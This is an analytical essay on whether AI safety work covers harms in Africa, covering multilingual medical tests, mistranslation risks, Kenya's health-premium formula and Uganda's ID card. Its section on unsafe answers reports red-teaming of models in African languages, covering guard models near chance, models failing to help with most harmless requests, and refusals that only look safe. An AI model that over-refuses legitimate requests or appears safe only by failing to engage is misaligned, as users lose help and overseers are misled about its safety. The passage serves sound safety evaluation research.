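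The panel also compares job markets. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. This is weaker evidence than the eye screening example, because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs and the two countries differ in many other ways. The comparison also doesn't include an African country or one that lacks courts.

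Orembo's claim about safety rules assumes that risk tiers and transparency reports can work reasonably well in countries with strong institutions, but the Scientific Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument and only thin evidence that they work anywhere. They may do little in Belgium either. Orembo also says that Africa's 54 countries differ enormously in institutional capacity, so her claim has to be checked country by country, and perhaps agency by agency. The panel reports that studies in Kenya found better outcomes when AI supported clinical work in English, so an African health system can evidently use AI well when conditions are right.

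### What the Scientific Panel wrote

Orembo says the Scientific Panel "reached a similar conclusion" to hers about safety rules and weak institutions. This is partly right, but some passages she leaves out support her better than some of those she draws on.

Orembo says the panel attributes the Global South's larger share of AI risk to structural weaknesses, a lack of domestic AI infrastructure and reliance on foreign technology. The panel says that the Global South is "disproportionately exposed due to structural vulnerabilities", and it blames weak defences, foreign software and gaps in data that make systems perform worse locally. It discusses the shortage of AI infrastructure separately, as part of the divide between countries, so her summary is fair.

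But that finding comes from the panel's chapter on security, next to points about cyberattacks, deception and loss of control, which are mostly model risks by Orembo's definition. It therefore supports the view that frontier dangers could hit poor countries hardest at least as much as it supports her argument. The panel's discussion of human rights would serve her better. There, the panel says that discriminatory AI has a disproportionate impact in "global majority communities", a term for the peoples who make up most of the world's population. It also says that many systems used to make decisions about people are too opaque, which hinders justice and effective remedies. Both points concern deployment risks, and Orembo cites neither.

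Orembo correctly reports the example of a machine that translated antibiotics as insecticides. She also writes that the panel warned AI systems are "least predictable" in the low-resource environments where much of the Global South lives. The body of the report contains neither that phrase nor an equivalent finding about predictability. Orembo does not put the words in quotation marks, so she was probably paraphrasing. The closest findings are that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English, and that missing data reduces performance in local contexts.

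Whether an AI system's errors are predictable affects what a government should do. If a translation system gets the same 50 medical terms wrong every time, a clinic can give its nurses a list of terms to check. If the errors change from day to day, a list won't help and the clinic may have to stop using the system. The panel's text supports the claim that AI works worse and less safely in these settings, but Orembo would need another source to show that it is also less predictable.

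Orembo does not mention the passage that best supports her argument. In its chapter on governance, the panel states that "the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system", including the model, its tools, its environment and its users, and "not the model alone". Evaluators who followed this advice could not call a welfare program safe after testing only its model in a laboratory. They would also have to look at what the program is connected to, how officials use it and what happens when it gives a wrong answer.

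Even so, the panel's unit is narrower than Orembo's. For this point, the panel cites research on the reliability of AI agents, which complicate testing because they use tools and act in changing surroundings. In a benefits office, the user is the official, not the mother whose payment stops or the judge who might hear her appeal. An evaluator could include the mother and the judge by reading "environment" broadly, but the panel does not say so. Orembo's idea of relational risk clearly covers both.

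### The same harms under other headings

An obvious objection to Orembo is that people in Geneva did discuss these harms, though not as safety problems. Guterres condemned discrimination when discussing red lines and called for investment in developing countries when discussing capacity. He also warned that the divide in AI could become "a development gap, a security gap and a sovereignty gap". Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the meeting, said at the opening that digital tools help people tremendously when backed by "strong public institutions". In the transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, his co-chair from El Salvador says that taking part effectively requires more than being in the room, and that countries need skills, financing and institutions, among other things. Orembo makes nearly the same point in remarking that Africa needs more than a seat at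 existing safety tables.

Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote, also says that people harmed by AI decisions often have no clear way to challenge them. It lists this problem under human rights. The report adds that AI is changing welfare, farming and healthcare in the Global South faster than institutions can monitor, which it lists under safety.

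The wider safety literature also has categories, at least on paper, for many of the harms that Orembo says it misses. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic harm, and Segun placed African cases in all three. He counted Zimbabwe's facial recognition cameras and Ugandan police profiling of activists as malicious use, bad advice from health chatbots as malfunction, and the loss of outsourced jobs to automation as systemic harm.

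Orembo's best reply is that calling a harm a safety problem affects what people do about it. She says the Geneva speeches raised the question of who decides what counts as a safety problem. Guterres asked for tests only in his remarks on safety. He stated a principle on discrimination but did not ask for tests of whether anybody follows it. If governments follow his scheme, they will test for the problems they classify as safety problems, but may respond to an unfair benefits system with only a statement of principle.

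The label's effect on funding is less clear, because Guterres asked for money to build capacity. His proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. But to find out whether a benefits system is harming people, investigators have to interview claimants, read case files and compare the software's decisions with what the law requires. That work does not fit neatly into a safety budget for frontier systems or a capacity budget for computers and training, so it could easily go unfunded.

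The Global Network Initiative document shows that other groups also want to use the safety label. The coalitions ask governments to go "beyond technical safety" by adding social audits and local evaluations. They want AI systems in clinics, courts and social protection to meet minimum performance standards for different groups of people. They also insist that deepfake sexual images and other AI-assisted violence against women are safety failures in their own right.

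Some people sympathetic to these concerns question whether the "safety" label helps. At the Cape Town webinar, Jantina De Vries responded to Segun by asking whether ethics loses its critical edge once it becomes part of safety. According to EthicsLab's summary, she worries that people may start to treat political problems as technical ones, or assume that preventing harm is the same as achieving justice. For example, a digital identity scheme might pass tests for accuracy, security and bias, and the government could then present the results as an answer to citizens who never wanted the scheme.

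Human rights are backed by binding law, which AI safety often lacks. Discrimination is illegal in most countries, while frontier testing often depends on companies agreeing to it. A person who loses a pension because of an algorithm may do better with a legal claim than with an evaluation report. But a legal claim needs a court that will hear it in reasonable time, and Orembo says courts are among the institutions that many countries cannot rely on. A test before launch could stop a bad system before thousands of people have to sue, which is a good reason to treat such harms as safety problems as well as human rights violations, especially where courts are slow.

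### Which steps need evidence

Orembo's claim that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm is nearly true by definition. A test of whether a model can help design a virus does not measure whether a welfare office listens to appeals. One real case would prove the claim, and people who run frontier tests can accept it. Similarly, a car can pass a crash test and still kill someone on an unlit road, and people generally respond by lighting the road while keeping the crash test.

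The ideas that risk is relational and that a disclosure achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it are also mainly conceptual. Facts can show how much they matter in a given place, but a reader can accept both without data from Africa.

The other claims are factual. Someone could check whether international safety work mostly measures model risk by reading the evaluations that the institutes and companies publish. To establish whether many African harms are deployment risks, an investigator would need actual cases and evidence of whether the software, the institution or both caused the damage. Orembo names four kinds of system but no particular product, agency or victim. An investigator could also measure the weakness of supporting institutions by sampling automated decisions and finding out how many were wrong, how many of those the agency corrected, and how long the corrections took.

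Orembo does not estimate how much harm an additional evaluator could prevent by studying a benefits office in Nairobi, compared with testing another frontier model in London. Governments would need that estimate to judge her call to change the agenda. Even if deployment harms are common, they might be hard to find through testing, or cheaper to prevent by hiring more appeals officers.

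## Whether safety test results hold in African languages

Language is the easiest part of Orembo's argument to test. An evaluator can put the same request to a model in English and in Hausa and compare the answers. If they are equally accurate and safe, test results from London largely hold in Kano. Many such comparisons have found that the best models now do nearly as well on medical questions in Swahili and Zulu as in English. Results are much worse for cheaper models, for languages with less text and for the handling of dangerous requests.

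### Why an English result may not carry over

A language model learns what words mean from the text around them, so it needs a great deal of text. Many African languages have little text online, and what exists may leave out whole subjects. A model might often see a word for "mass" used to mean a collection of things but never a lump in the body. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down* describes SAHARA, a set of standard tests covering 517 African languages. Hausa, Oromo and Kinyarwanda were among the lowest-scoring languages, although millions of people speak them. SAHARA's developers attribute the low scores to uneven data, not to the difficulty of the languages.

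Cost is another obstacle. Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. The software learns its tokens mostly from well-documented languages, so a common English word may be a single token while a Tigrinya word breaks into several. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* puts the cost of AI in other languages at up to five times that of equivalent use in English, and describes such systems as slower and less responsive to safeguards. Tokenisation is probably one reason for the extra cost, since companies usually charge by the token. Testers face this cost as well as users. A budget that pays for 10,000 test questions in English would pay for only 2,000 at five times the price.

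Safety training may also work less well in African languages. After a model has learned from general text, its developer trains it on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. If most of these examples are in English, the model may detect a dangerous request in English but miss it in Yoruba, or detect it but lack the vocabulary to refuse clearly. Many services also run a guard model, a separate program that labels each request safe or unsafe, and it can fail in the same way. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety research has concentrated on English and that most safety tests in African languages contain only a few hundred examples per language.

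Somebody also has to judge the answers. Rating medical advice in Tigrinya requires knowing both Tigrinya and medicine, and few people who know both are free to grade chatbots. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, took two years and 23 physicians and other medical experts to build. Evaluators often use a second AI model as a cheaper judge, but its marks can be misleading too. HealMed's AI judge usually gave higher marks when the questions and model answers were raw machine translations than when experts had corrected them, possibly because it favoured literal wording.

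### How "antibiotics" became "insecticide"

The best-known example in this debate is the machine translation of "antibiotics" as "insecticide", which both Orembo and the Scientific Panel mention. It comes from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, in which Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) tested Google Translate from English into Amharic and Tigrinya. They chose Google Translate because anyone can use it and because earlier research had found physicians using such tools to communicate with patients.

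The researchers used 500 sentences for each language. Half came from World Health Organization health pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries, which tell patients what happened to them and what to do at home. To find a wide range of errors, they translated candidate sentences into the target language and back into English, and measured how much the meaning had changed. They picked sentences from three bands, from badly changed to nearly intact. They also selected by the number of medical terms, because these had caused the most trouble in a pilot.

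Two of the researchers, each a native speaker of one of the languages, judged whether each translation preserved the meaning and rated the danger of any error from clinically insignificant to life-threatening. A physician who speaks both languages checked their labels, and the group settled disagreements in weekly meetings. They sorted the errors into six types.

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
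| Medical terms and procedures | "Antivenom" became "anti-nutrients" |
| Omission | "Strict non-weight bearing" lost its "non", reversing the instruction |
| Synonyms | "Stool", in the medical sense, became a small chair |
| Word order and tense | A blood transfusion the patient had already received became a future one |
| Figurative language | Advice to "wean down" a medicine became advice to cut off breasts |
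| Measurement units | 5 pounds became 5 kilograms |

Across the two languages combined, Google Translate failed to preserve the meaning of 46.6% of sentences from discharge summaries and 38.5% of those from general health pages. In each language, over 17% of the mistranslations in the discharge summaries posed a high clinical risk. In Amharic, 7.75% of the mistranslations in the discharge summaries were life-threatening, compared with a single sentence from the health pages. If Amharic's failure rate was close to the combined one, about nine of 250 discharge sentences had life-threatening errors. A hospital that found the tool good enough for general health information would therefore have learned little about whether it could safely translate discharge instructions.

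One discharge instruction shows how such an error could reach a patient. The English said that antibiotics given through a drip had improved the infection, so the hospital was sending the patient home with antibiotics to take by mouth. (The researchers reworded the published examples because of the data's licence.) Google Translate used a Tigrinya word for insecticide both times, so the translation said that the hospital had put insecticide into the patient's veins and that the patient could now go home with insecticide to swallow. The researchers rated this translation life-threatening. The Scientific Panel's short version of the example includes only the drip, but the second part is more dangerous because it tells the patient what to do next.

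A patient might realise that "insecticide" must be a mistake, but the error with "non-weight bearing" is harder to catch because an instruction to put weight on an injured leg sounds sensible. Medical terms caused most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. Omissions were especially likely to be life-threatening, since the missing word could be "not" or the name of the medicine.

The insecticide error was also consistent, since Google Translate made it in both sets of sentences. It repeatedly confused other terms too, such as gonorrhoea with diabetes in Tigrinya. These repeated errors are evidence against Orembo's suggestion that AI is least predictable in such settings, at least for these words, though a dropped "not" is harder to anticipate.

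Nigatu and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the translations without changing Google Translate itself. In one, the AI model Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the English in plainer words. This helped with some ambiguous terms and correctly converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms. But the model also added unsupported details. It changed "stump" to the remaining part of the patient's hand, although the original did not say which limb the patient had lost.

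The other method was to translate into Arabic first and then into the target language. Arabic is related to Amharic and Tigrinya but has far more text available, and Google Translate handled it much better in the pilot. Going through Arabic corrected a sentence that had described a "progressing" disease, meaning one getting worse, as improving. In the discharge summaries, the share of translations with a high clinical risk fell by 6.8 percentage points in Tigrinya with translation through Arabic, and by 3.6 points in Amharic with rewriting. Both methods left some life-threatening errors in the summaries, and "antibiotics" still became "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Clearer English does not help when the system lacks the right word in the target language.

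The researchers picked sentences likely to go wrong in different ways, so the 46.6% figure does not measure how often Google Translate garbles ordinary sentences. They tested single sentences from one American hospital and did not follow patients to see whether anyone was harmed. But a small pilot with 50 randomly chosen sentences showed the same general pattern. Errors were clinically insignificant in 96% of the Arabic translations and 80% of the Hindi ones, while Bengali, Amharic and Tigrinya all had some life-threatening errors.

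Google Translate is also a translation product, not a frontier model, so the main results are weak evidence about the systems that safety institutes mostly test. The researchers tried GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a few Amharic sentences, and it invented words and turned "antivenoms" into "poisonous medicines". Newer general-purpose models may do better. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with an older dedicated translation system on World Health Organization training material in nine languages, including Somali. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.3 out of 100 for similarity to professional translations, against 50.5 for the older system. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3, scored slightly lower than the older system. These scores measure overlap with a good translation and do not count dangerous errors, so a translation that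 drops one "not" can still score very well.

### Medical questions in current models

HealMed provides the best evidence on how recent models handle medicine in African languages. It contains 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu, and two medical experts checked each translation. HealMed tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one medical statement followed from another. It then compared their average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu with that in six languages that have plenty of text, such as English and Japanese.

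| Model | Loss of accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Five closed models: GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 9.7 |
| Three models specialised in medicine | 13.6 to 20.8 |
| Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode (open) | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 26.8 |

The closed models, which companies run on their own servers, answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly in the three languages. None of the open or medical models exceeded 60%. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, but one lost nearly three times as much accuracy as the other. A ministry that compared only their overall scores would not have seen this difference.

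The table's averages include Thai, which makes the losses look smaller than they are in African languages. Across all 14 models, accuracy was on average 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. If a closed model did as well in Thai as in the six richer languages, its average loss in Swahili and Zulu would be one and a half times the figure in the table, or about 8 points at most, which is still far smaller than the open models' losses.

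When experts corrected the machine-translated questions, scores changed by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, with some rising and others falling. An evaluator who relied on machine translation could easily blame the model for a bad question, or blame the question for a bad model.

HealMed also had ten models write answers in their own words, which is closer to how people use chatbots. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the richer languages and 4.35 in the other three, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.93 in both groups. The other eight models all scored lower in those three languages. Across the ten models, 59.7% of answers in Zulu and 47.2% in Swahili scored below 3, compared with 10.3% in English. The most common faults were bad medical terminology and poor fluency, but the judge also gave 22.5% of Zulu answers and 16.6% of Swahili answers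 a low score for safety.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) had human experts grade answers to a much smaller set of 30 health questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 out of 1 in Swahili and 0.54 in Yoruba, while the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.66 and 0.61. Both did at least as well in Swahili as in French. This is weak evidence because there were few questions and each language had different graders, but it suggests that an open model does not necessarily do much worse outside the major languages.

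Results also vary between African languages. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested whether models could check health claims against evidence in ten of these languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 84 out of 100 in English, 81 in Swahili, 76 in Twi and 74 in Wolof. The small open model Gemma 3 12B averaged only about 50 across the African languages. Testing even the stronger model only in Swahili would therefore have overstated how well it performed in Wolof.

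These tests use exam questions and written claims, but real patients describe their symptoms less neatly, so trials in clinics such as those in Kenya and Rwanda are better evidence of whether AI helps. The tests do show that choosing a better model can remove most of the language gap for some tasks. However, the best-performing models are closed, so a health service has to keep paying a foreign company to use them, possibly more per answer than it would in English. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that open models let developers in the Global South adapt AI to local needs and keep sensitive data in the country. HealMed's results suggest that a health service that chooses an open model for those reasons may have to accept much worse performance in Zulu.

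### Unsafe answers, and answers that only look safe

A model can answer medical questions well in Swahili and still respond badly when someone asks it for help with a crime. The Scientific Panel's statement that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages rests on two papers. One, the study by Nigatu and colleagues, is about mistranslation rather than requests for harmful help. The other, by Wang and colleagues, is from 2024, and companies have since replaced the models of that time. Newer research supports the panel's claim better, but also shows that some models look safer in African languages than they are.

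Azime and colleagues built AfriGuard to test safety in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They used the AI model Grok 3 to write scenarios set in particular countries, and native speakers checked whether these were realistic. Each scenario led to two harmless requests and two harmful ones. A land dispute, for example, might lead to a question about finding a mediator and a request for help threatening the neighbours. Because the harmless and harmful requests share a scenario, a model cannot succeed by treating every mention of a land dispute as dangerous. Three native speakers labelled each request, and annotators corrected the machine translations.

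The test's ten categories of harm draw partly on the work of Research ICT Africa, Orembo's organisation, and of Samuel Segun, who also co-wrote AfriGuard. So African researchers' views about what counts as harm can become part of an ordinary model test.

Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages, on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%, since about half the requests were harmful. The guard models that were better at recognising harmful requests often had larger drops in score when the language changed from English, so a good score in English did not guarantee a good score in an African language.

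Azime and colleagues also tested general-purpose models, including closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These models identified harmful requests better than the guard models did, but scored below 60% on responding appropriately, meaning refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. When they did not help with a harmful request, this was often because their reply was too poor to be useful rather than because they refused.

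*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) shows how misleading refusal counts can be. One model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful requests it was given in Hausa, but a second AI model rated about 481 of the replies poor and only two good. The first model also failed to help with 74.4% of harmless requests. It often did not engage with the Hausa at all, so it had little chance to say anything harmful.

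This kind of safety may not last. If a developer improves the model's Hausa without also improving its safety training in Hausa, the model may become able to give harmful help that it previously could not express. It would seem to have suddenly become less safe, although it never had reliable safeguards in that language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested some older models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most were more likely to give unsafe help in these languages than in English, and their weak Yoruba hid part of the danger.

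An evaluator can guard against the mistake by including harmless requests and asking a fluent speaker to read the replies. Software alone may not be enough, because existing programs for detecting refusals also work poorly in African languages. Azime and colleagues trained new ones that performed 43.9% better on average. They also found that extra training on examples from several languages substantially improved models' safety, and that their small guard models could compete with models up to 30 times larger. This part of Orembo's complaint therefore has a fairly ordinary technical remedy, provided there is funding for the examples and the native speakers.

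### Whether the gaps are narrowing

The Scientific Panel states that performance gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing". Judging by their titles, the three works it cites are a survey of social bias in multilingual models, a survey of gender bias, and a list of research questions about AI for the Global South. These are odd sources for a claim about how performance has changed over time.

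A more obvious source would be *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), which the panel cites for other points and which panel member Anna Korhonen co-wrote. The paper counts the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, using copies of the site saved each December from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models a year, while languages near the bottom gained about four. Igbo, with about 31 million speakers, had as many models as Breton, with about 200,000 speakers.

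The researchers measured the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has an equal share and 1 when one language has everything. It was 0.91, or 0.966 without multilingual models. They conclude that the divide is widening exponentially.

The paper also states that its count measures effort, not quality. An Igbo speaker is no worse off if developers upload another 10,000 English models, and may be better off if one multilingual model learns good Igbo. The count covers only models available for download, so it leaves out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, which did well in HealMed. The paper is strong evidence that developers neglect most languages, but it cannot show whether AI is getting better or worse for the people who speak them.

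Performance tests suggest that the best models have improved a lot. In *Bridging the Gap* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 61.2% in English and between 50.4% and 51.0% in 11 African languages on a two-choice reasoning test, where guessing would score 50%. Less than two years later, HealMed found that closed models' accuracy in African languages was within a few points of their accuracy in better-resourced languages. These results do not measure a trend because the tests and models were different. HealMed also includes a small comparison of refusals by two generations of OpenAI models. GPT-4o refused to answer 1.5% of medical questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu but none in English, while the later GPT-5.4 refused none in any of the three.

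Model size also seems to help. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) tested how well models find information in long texts and found smaller gaps between languages in larger models. But the gap grew as the texts got longer, and models struggled with Swahili and Sesotho even in short ones. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that models' accuracy on grammar was still close to chance in the languages with the least text. Better technology may therefore improve results in Swahili long before it does so in a language with hardly any writing online.

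New uses of AI can also open new language gaps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents in several languages, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 generally did better in English than even in Spanish, German or French. Researchers at Stanford University (2025) expected language gaps to grow, and they may prove right about agents. A government that waits for chatbots to work as well in Hausa as in English could find that English speakers are using agents by then.

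The panel's statement is therefore too broad. The gap on medical questions has become small for the best closed models in Swahili and probably in Zulu, but it remains large for open models and for less documented languages. To measure the trend properly, researchers would need to ask each new generation of models the same questions in the same languages and have fluent speakers check the answers.

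They could start with Tigrinya. HealMed, AfrIFact, AfriGuard and the OpenWHO comparison all left it out, so none of them shows whether a current frontier model would still tell a patient to swallow insecticide. Nigatu and colleagues have already prepared 500 sentences that could help test this.

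## Whether the harm comes from the AI system or the institution using it

Orembo blames credit scoring, digital identity and automated welfare for harm in Africa, and there is good evidence for the last two. In Kenya, the formula that sets health insurance premiums seems to overestimate the incomes of most very poor households. Consultants had warned officials before they launched it. In Uganda, older people have missed out on cash grants because they lack a national identity card. The software contributed a lot to the harm in Kenya and very little in Uganda, but both governments chose to make essential services depend on it.

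### How Kenya's insurance formula overcharges poor households

Kenya replaced its old public health insurer with the Social Health Authority in October 2024. Every household is supposed to contribute 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of KSh300 (about US$2.30) a month. Employers deduct this from salaries, but about 83% of Kenya's workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) explains that their households fill in a questionnaire about their housing, services and family members, which the Authority uses to estimate their income. Economists call this a proxy means test.

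In May 2026, Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian published an investigation of the test. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how the journalists obtained the list of questions and the general formula after Kenya's Ombudsman pressed the Authority. The model is a linear regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. It predicts a household's consumption per person by adding up weights for 43 characteristics, such as the material of the roof or whether the family owns a radio. The weights differ for urban and rural homes.

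The Authority did not disclose the weights, so the journalists estimated their own from the same 2021 survey of 17,000 households. They built the model on 80% of the households and tested it on the other 20%. Lighthouse Reports found that the model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and got only 16% right. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the richest.

Errors in this direction are a normal result of regression. A roof and a radio explain only part of the difference between a rich family and a poor one, so the predictions end up closer to the average than the true values are. The share of the variation that a model explains is called R-squared, and it was 0.66 for the urban model and 0.46 for the rural one. Because the model works with logarithms, the average error is roughly:

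estimated ÷ actual consumption = (typical ÷ actual consumption)^(1 − R-squared)

| Household's actual consumption | Estimate as a multiple of the truth, rural | Estimate as a multiple of the truth, urban |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the typical amount | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Half the typical amount | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| The typical amount | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Twice the typical amount | 0.7 | 0.8 |

These multiples are illustrative and do not come from the audit. Individual households can do much better or worse. One elderly couple in the survey, farmers in Murang'a County, sometimes skipped meals because they had no food. Under the rebuilt model, they would pay more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and the husband had done a year of vocational training.

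### The warnings before launch

The mathematics made errors likely for both rich and poor people, but officials could choose which group would bear more of them. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the journalists that the government prioritized assessing the rich correctly, even if that meant overcharging the poor. He reasoned, according to The Elephant's *Hiding behind AI* (2026), that a rich person who pays too little will never admit it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal. The designers relied on an institution to correct errors they expected the software to make.

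IDinsight, a consultancy that examined the system before the launch, called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It said the survey had very few data points from the poorest areas and predated several economic shocks. It suggested adjustments that, by its own estimate, improved predictions for low-income households by 7% but did not guarantee a better model overall. When the journalists tested those adjustments on the survey data, the share of households placed in the correct income band fell from 54% to 47%. It is unclear whether the Authority adopted the adjustments. One engineer said the government had also asked whether the model could be made to bring in more money.

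The Authority says the test is fairer than the system it replaced. The old insurer charged informal workers a flat KSh500 a month, which was 5% of income for someone earning KSh10,000, while a person earning KSh1 million paid 0.17%. The Authority also said, in a statement reported by Nairobi Leo, that it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each to protect people whose income the model overestimates. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that the Authority assesses 92% of informal households at KSh850 a month or less.

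The banding is a serious objection because the journalists tested a reconstruction that may leave out such adjustments, so the real overcharging could be smaller than they found. But the 92% figure does not refute their finding, since it includes any household that should pay KSh300 and is billed KSh800. By the Authority's own figures, only 45% of households owe KSh500 or less, so more than half now owe more than the old flat fee. A household earning KSh10,000 is better off than before only if the model estimates its income at below about KSh18,000.

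The Authority could settle much of this by asking a new sample of households what they consume and comparing their answers with the premiums it has set for them.

### Patients, appeals and the courts

Peris Nduta washes clothes for a living in Dandora, a poor part of Nairobi. After she broke her leg badly, the hospital told her to pay KSh7,800, a year of premiums at KSh650 a month, before it would operate. Her friends raised less than half. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, but she could not afford further premiums or aftercare. Even a correct estimate of her income might not have helped her much, because she would still have needed KSh3,600 at once for a year at the minimum rate.

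Nobody has counted the people whom the formula has kept from treatment. A health volunteer who registers families told the journalists that people are dying at home, which is serious testimony but doesn't establish how often it happens. Payment records give some idea of the scale. According to Africa Check, the Authority had 16.81 million principal members in March 2026, 12.6 million of them informal workers and 4.2 million formal workers, but only 4.78 million members were actively contributing. Employers deduct formal workers' contributions automatically, so if nearly all of those workers were paying, only about 600,000 informal workers were. Some of the others may not have contributed for reasons unrelated to the formula, such as the Authority's failure to reimburse some hospitals.

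Kenyans can appeal against their premium, so this is not quite the welfare system without appeal that Orembo describes. But when Florence Atieno, who was pregnant, used the automated appeal line, it rejected her request without explanation. The Authority says it is making appeals simpler and faster, but it has not said how many people have appealed or how many succeeded. Khaoya's justification for the design depends on those numbers.

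The High Court has intervened twice. In July 2024 it struck down the laws behind the scheme for lack of public participation (Kenya Law, 2024). The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend that ruling and launched the scheme in October. In March 2026 another High Court judge accepted the legal framework but found the launch unconstitutional, because the government had started before registration and the computer systems were ready. Patients had gone without dialysis and cancer treatment, according to Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026).

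The judge left the scheme running because stopping it could have done more harm to the 18.7 million people already enrolled. He gave the government 90 days to produce a plan that included fair means testing for informal workers, and ordered quarterly progress reports for a year (Gitonga, 2026, *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*). The ruling is strong evidence of harm from a rushed launch but weaker evidence about the formula, which the judge told the government to make fair without auditing it himself. In November, Africa Check still described a means test based on the same sort of questionnaire.

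An ombudsman, journalists and a court in Kenya all did what Orembo says such institutions should do. Their work exposed the fault and led to an order to fix it, but it did not get Nduta her aftercare.

### What Kenya could have done instead

Before the reform, only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover as of 2023, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026), and the rest mostly paid at the clinic or asked friends and relatives for money. Insurance with a flawed premium could still be an improvement for a family that can afford it and later needs an expensive operation.

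It is also unclear whether human judgment would be more accurate. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the formula with other ways of finding poor households. It cites research in which similar tests missed between 44% and 71% of the poor in four countries, but also studies in which they did better than asking communities to choose. According to *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem*, people involved in Kenya's health reforms worried that the test could miss what local people understand as poverty.

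Kenya could also have kept the formula but changed who its errors favoured, for example by charging every informal household the KSh300 minimum unless there was strong evidence of wealth. Fewer poor people would have paid too much, but the government would have collected less from the rich. This was a choice about money, and better software would have reduced the trade-off but not removed it. Politicians can revisit such choices. In July 2026 President William Ruto announced plans to drop means-tested university funding, and allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance.

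### Uganda's identity card

Uganda introduced its national identity system, Ndaga Muntu, in 2014. The software stores personal details and fingerprints, and checks whether a person matches a record. It doesn't predict anything, and few people would call it AI. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* explains that the system's power comes from a 2015 law that requires public services to ask for the card or its number.

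People without the card can lose access to medical care and to a monthly cash grant for older people. In February 2022 the government said that 54,559 older people would miss the grant because they had no card, according to Nile Post's *Gov’t dragged to court over mandatory use of national IDs by elderly* (2022). This is the firmest count of harm in any of the African cases. Taylor (2021) cited government data showing that a quarter of adults, 4.5 million people, had no card in 2020, and reported that health centres had turned away pregnant women.

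An opinion article by a law student in The Observer explains why older people struggle to register. Scanners may fail to read worn fingerprints, the journey to an office can cost too much, and many people do not know their exact date of birth. Someone with a misspelt name may need a sworn declaration and a police report to correct it. The article adds that only 17.6% of people aged 80 and over had received the grant by the 2024 census, but it does not show how many of the rest lacked the grant because of the card.

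Three civil society groups sued in April 2022. Biometric Update's *Ugandan digital ID on trial* reports that the government replied that the card keeps out ineligible claimants and excludes nobody. That is hard to reconcile with the government's own figure of 54,559. Daily Monitor's *AG asks court to dismiss petition against use of national IDs* reports that the identity authority also pointed to its 117 offices around the country, but these do not help people who cannot afford the journey.

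The High Court ruled in 2025, more than three years after the groups sued. The judge accepted that "misfeasance" by the agencies had excluded eligible people, but he ordered no reforms, and older people without a Ndaga Muntu card still cannot get the grant. According to *The Ghost in the Machine*, a case study on the website GlobalSouth.AI, he also reasoned that Ndaga Muntu is not a digital identity system because it works mainly offline.

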